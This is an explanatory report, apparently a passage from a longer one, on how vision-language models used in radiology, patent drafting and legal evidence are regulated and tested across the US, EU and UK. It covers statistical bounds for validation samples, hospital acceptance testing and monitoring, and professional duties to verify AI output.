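A change control plan covers the maker's own updates and does not authorize a hospital to fine-tune the product on local scans. Hospitals that want to do this would need the maker to include local fine-tuning in the plan, with a test of each local version, or would have to take on regulatory responsibilities that most of them are not equipped for.

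AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes a request from within the industry to exempt radiology AI from premarket notification. According to the petition, the US process is burdensome and leads companies to offer American hospitals cut-down versions of their products. An exemption could bring broader products to market sooner. But the figures on ChestView's thresholds are public only because Gleamer had to apply, so any replacement for the current process would need another way to give buyers such results.

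### Europe and the UK

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, a company must show that its product meets general safety and performance requirements and provide clinical evidence for the intended purpose. A 510(k)-style comparison is not central to this process. Under Rule 11, diagnostic software is normally class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An independent organisation called a notified body checks products in these classes before the maker can apply the CE mark and sell them across the EU.

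A report-drafting product, a2z-Drafter, has already passed this process as a class IIb device. It supports drafting for CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. The company's US products have a much narrower role, flagging 26 findings on abdomen and pelvis scans so that radiologists can read urgent cases first. Each finding had its own definition and performance test.

The gap between 182 findings in Europe and 26 in the US partly reflects different body parts and tasks, so it does not prove that European checks are weaker. But outsiders have little information for judging those checks. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices, but not for class IIb software. In its announcement, a2z Radiology AI calls the 182 findings validated but does not give accuracy for any of them or state whether a vision-language model writes the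 drafts.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. Makers will have to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep logs, declare accuracy in the instructions, and design the product so that people can oversee it. The oversight provision specifically mentions automation bias. Accuracy must be appropriate to the product's purpose, but the Act does not name ECE or any other calibration measure.

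In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, a law postponing these duties, had entered into force. High-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for the uses listed in the Act, which include some systems used by courts. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed that most high-risk rules should no longer apply directly to medical devices, arguing that device law already covers much the same matters.

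The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Its AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies, the regulator and health-service staff work out how to test products that don't fit existing rules well. To sell their products, companies that take part still need a UK marking or, under transitional arrangements in Great Britain, a CE marking.

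The Airlock's pilot included Philips software that drafts the concluding summary of a radiology report from the radiologist's written findings. This project can help the MHRA decide how to test for invented statements. But the software does not have to read the scan, so the project would not test the main risk of a report-drafting VLM, which is that it misreads the scan. Another pilot project examined how to monitor AI across hospitals after installation, which is closer to the problem hospitals face with any of these systems.

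### What 300 cases without an error can establish

Suppose a hospital tests a drafting system on 300 X-rays and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that still gives a 5% chance of a clean result comes from

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p = 0.00994, or about 1%. When the number of cases n is large, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%.

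| Cases checked, with no serious errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Possible serious errors in 100,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Reader studies with 300 cases are realistic. According to Innolitics, the reader study for DeepTek's chest X-ray software used 24 radiologists and 300 X-rays from 13 US hospitals. It measured how well doctors read X-rays with the software and was not designed to establish a rate of serious errors. If all 24 radiologists read every X-ray, they would produce 7,200 readings of the same 300 X-rays. Adding readers makes the estimate of the software's average effect on doctors more certain, but it adds no new examples of rare diseases.

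The bound for a single disease is much looser. If 30 of the 300 patients have a collapsed lung and the system detects all of them, it could still miss almost 10% of such cases. For a finding that appears once in 1,000 scans, a hospital would have to review about 300,000 consecutive scans to collect 300 examples. Developers can instead gather rare cases deliberately, which is good for measuring sensitivity but distorts estimates of how often alarms are false.

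Harrison.ai states that its products have processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incidents reported. If someone had carefully checked every study and found no serious errors, the 3/n bound would put the rate of serious errors below about one in five million. But nobody checks that many studies, and unnoticed errors are not reported, so the figure does not establish such a low rate. It also covers the company's existing products, so it is not a safety record for its new drafting software.

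### Acceptance testing and monitoring in hospitals

A hospital can begin with a silent test, in which the software drafts reports on current scans but radiologists do not see them. Staff then compare the drafts with the signed reports and send disagreements to another radiologist. This catches local problems that the maker's tests could miss, such as an unfamiliar scanner or an unusual mix of patients. A silent test cannot show whether radiologists will accept wrong drafts, so the hospital also needs a supervised trial with planted errors.

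Drawing on the stress tests described earlier, staff can send the system a blank image, another patient's X-ray, an image of the wrong body part and one with left and right reversed. They should know in advance what counts as a pass. The system should decline to read a blank image, for example. It may have no way to recognise another patient's X-ray, in which case the hospital has to match the patient and the file before either reaches the model.

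If the hospital plans to refer only uncertain cases to a radiologist, it also has to test the maker's referral threshold on its own patients. It should count errors among the cases it doesn't refer, separately for important diseases and patient groups.

After installation, small samples make it hard to notice a decline. Suppose staff check 200 random drafts a month and the usual rate of serious errors is 1%. They would expect two errors a month, and four if the rate doubled. But even at the old rate, chance alone would produce four or more in about one month out of seven. Over six months, they would expect 12 errors at the old rate and 24 at the doubled rate, and chance would rarely produce 24 at the old rate. A hospital would want to spot a sudden failure much sooner, so it also needs faster signals.

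Software can automatically track signals such as the share of scans with each finding, average confidence, the number of files the system declines, and how much radiologists change the draft reports. A jump in reported nodules after an update would be a reason to investigate. Fewer edits could mean either better drafts or less careful checking, so staff would still have to compare some drafts with the images.

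Professional bodies in the US encourage hospitals to test and monitor AI but mostly cannot require it. The American College of Radiology runs a voluntary recognition programme, ARCH-AI, that asks imaging departments to set up a governance group, keep an inventory of their AI, and monitor its performance. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025 that calls for local validation and monitoring. Neither specifies how many cases to test or a maximum calibration error for medical VLMs.

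Legal duties to report problems focus on harm. US device makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and EU and UK law require makers to run their own monitoring systems and report serious incidents. These rules usually would not cover a wrong sentence that a radiologist deletes from a draft, but such near misses are the most plentiful evidence of how a drafting model fails. A hospital that keeps its drafts, as Northwestern did, can study these errors without waiting for a patient to be harmed. If it also records the model's version number, it can see whether an update changed the errors.

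### Limits that developers set

Developers of general-purpose medical models often leave validation to whoever builds a product with them. Google states in MedGemma's model card that the model's outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment, and that those building on the model should validate and adapt it for their own use. Under the terms of use, they are also responsible for obtaining any regulatory authorisation that clinical use requires. A hospital can download MedGemma and run it locally, but the model is not an approved diagnostic product.

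Such terms warn users and assign responsibility, but they do not stop somebody from pasting a patient's X-ray into a test version and acting on the answer. Google may have no way to know about a model that runs on a hospital's own computers. The restriction works only if the hospital controls who can use the model and for what.

HOPPR (2026) sells a chest X-ray VLM as a component for other companies to fine-tune. It keeps records of the training data and lets customers lock a version, both of which help a developer prepare evidence for a regulator. HOPPR claims strong results on internal benchmarks but gives no figures in its announcement. Even with those figures, a customer who fine-tunes the component would need to test it again, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

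### Patent applications

Patent offices regulate filings rather than the software used to draft them. In April 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) explained how its existing rules apply to AI tools. Anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, and simply trusting an AI tool's accuracy does not count as a reasonable inquiry. Applicants do not generally have to disclose that they used AI, unless this matters to whether the invention can be patented. The USPTO also warns applicants to check AI-drafted specifications for technical accuracy.

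The epi, the professional body for European patent attorneys, issued guidelines on generative AI in 2024. Under the guidelines, attorneys are responsible for their work whether or not they use AI, and should check its output and protect clients' confidential information. An unpublished drawing can reveal an invention, so an attorney has to consider where the image will be sent before evaluating whether a VLM can read it.

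Neither document requires a developer to test a model on patent drawings. Existing rules on drawings provide a limited check. In the US, the description and the drawings must contain the same reference numbers, so software can compare the numbers and catch any that are missing from either.

That comparison would miss swapped numbers. Suppose a drawing labels a touchscreen 180 and a speaker 160, and a model writes "touchscreen 160" and "speaker 180". Both numbers appear in the drawing and the text, so the lists match. Someone has to follow the leading lines to find the mistake. It is best to find it before filing, because patent law in the US and Europe forbids applicants from adding new technical content later. An attorney can correct an obvious slip, but may be unable to repair a description that left out or misdescribed an essential part.

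Patent offices also use AI. In 2025, the USPTO gave its design examiners DesignVision, which searches earlier designs using an image as the query. The office presented it as an addition to examiners' existing tools. A good test of such a tool would take old applications that examiners had rejected because of an earlier design, then count how often the search placed that design near the top of its results. The test would have to report drawings with broken lines separately, because the search could match the unclaimed features those lines show. The USPTO's guidance for applicants does not set such a test for the office's own software.

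### Lawyers' duty to check

For other legal work, the duty to verify comes mainly from professional rules. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty towards courts apply to their use of generative AI, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In England, after lawyers had cited cases that did not exist, the High Court warned in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources.

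An answer about a site plan is harder to check than a citation. If a VLM's output places a fence on the neighbour's side of a boundary, a lawyer has to compare it with the plan's scale, its key and the wording of the deed, and perhaps ask a surveyor. Checking the output against a second model's helps little if both models misread the same thin line.

These duties make somebody answerable for an error, which gives lawyers a strong reason to be careful, but they do not measure how often a tool is wrong. To find out, a firm could test the tool on 300 drawings that its staff had already interpreted and apply the same 3/n calculation as a hospital, though professional rules let the firm decide whether to do so.

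### Machine-generated evidence in US courts

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires that an expert's opinion help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A lawyer might try to avoid these requirements by offering a machine's conclusion without an expert to defend it. To prevent this, proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence that would have to satisfy Rule 702 if a person gave it. The proposed rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

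The federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. A new evidence rule needs approval from several judicial bodies and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to block it. Rule 707 is not in force and, on the normal timetable, could not take effect before December 2027.

If a party offered a VLM's reading of a police sketch as evidence that one car crossed the centre line, Rule 707 would require the judge to consider whether the method was reliable for that task. The other side could object if the system had been tested only on typed reports, or on sketches of rear-end collisions. It could also ask what the error rate was and whether the model's stated confidence was related to its accuracy. The rule would give lawyers a strong reason to produce tests on similar diagrams, but it would not specify which tests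 or how many examples a system must pass.

The proposal would not cover a lawyer's use of a VLM to prepare questions for a witness, or an agreement that both sides reach after consulting a VLM. A ruling that one conclusion is reliable enough to admit as evidence would not count as approval of the software for other cases.

### Courts under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates some court software before anybody offers its output as evidence. Its high-risk category includes systems meant to help judges, or people acting on their behalf, research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts. It also includes systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. Purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are not high-risk.

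A VLM sold to help judges interpret accident sketches would probably be high-risk under the courts provision. The same model sold to a private lawyer for preparing a claim would not be, even if its answer ended up before the same judge. The provision also does not cover patent attorneys' drafting tools. Whether it applies therefore depends heavily on who the maker expects to use the system.

From December 2027, the maker of such a court system will have to show that its accuracy suits its purpose and that its test data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the stated purpose includes reading site plans, testing the system only on written judgments would be hard to defend. None of the other legal regimes comes as close to requiring tests on diagrams. The Act does not specifically require tests for misplaced reference numbers or ambiguous boundary lines, so the maker would first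 have to recognise those as risks.
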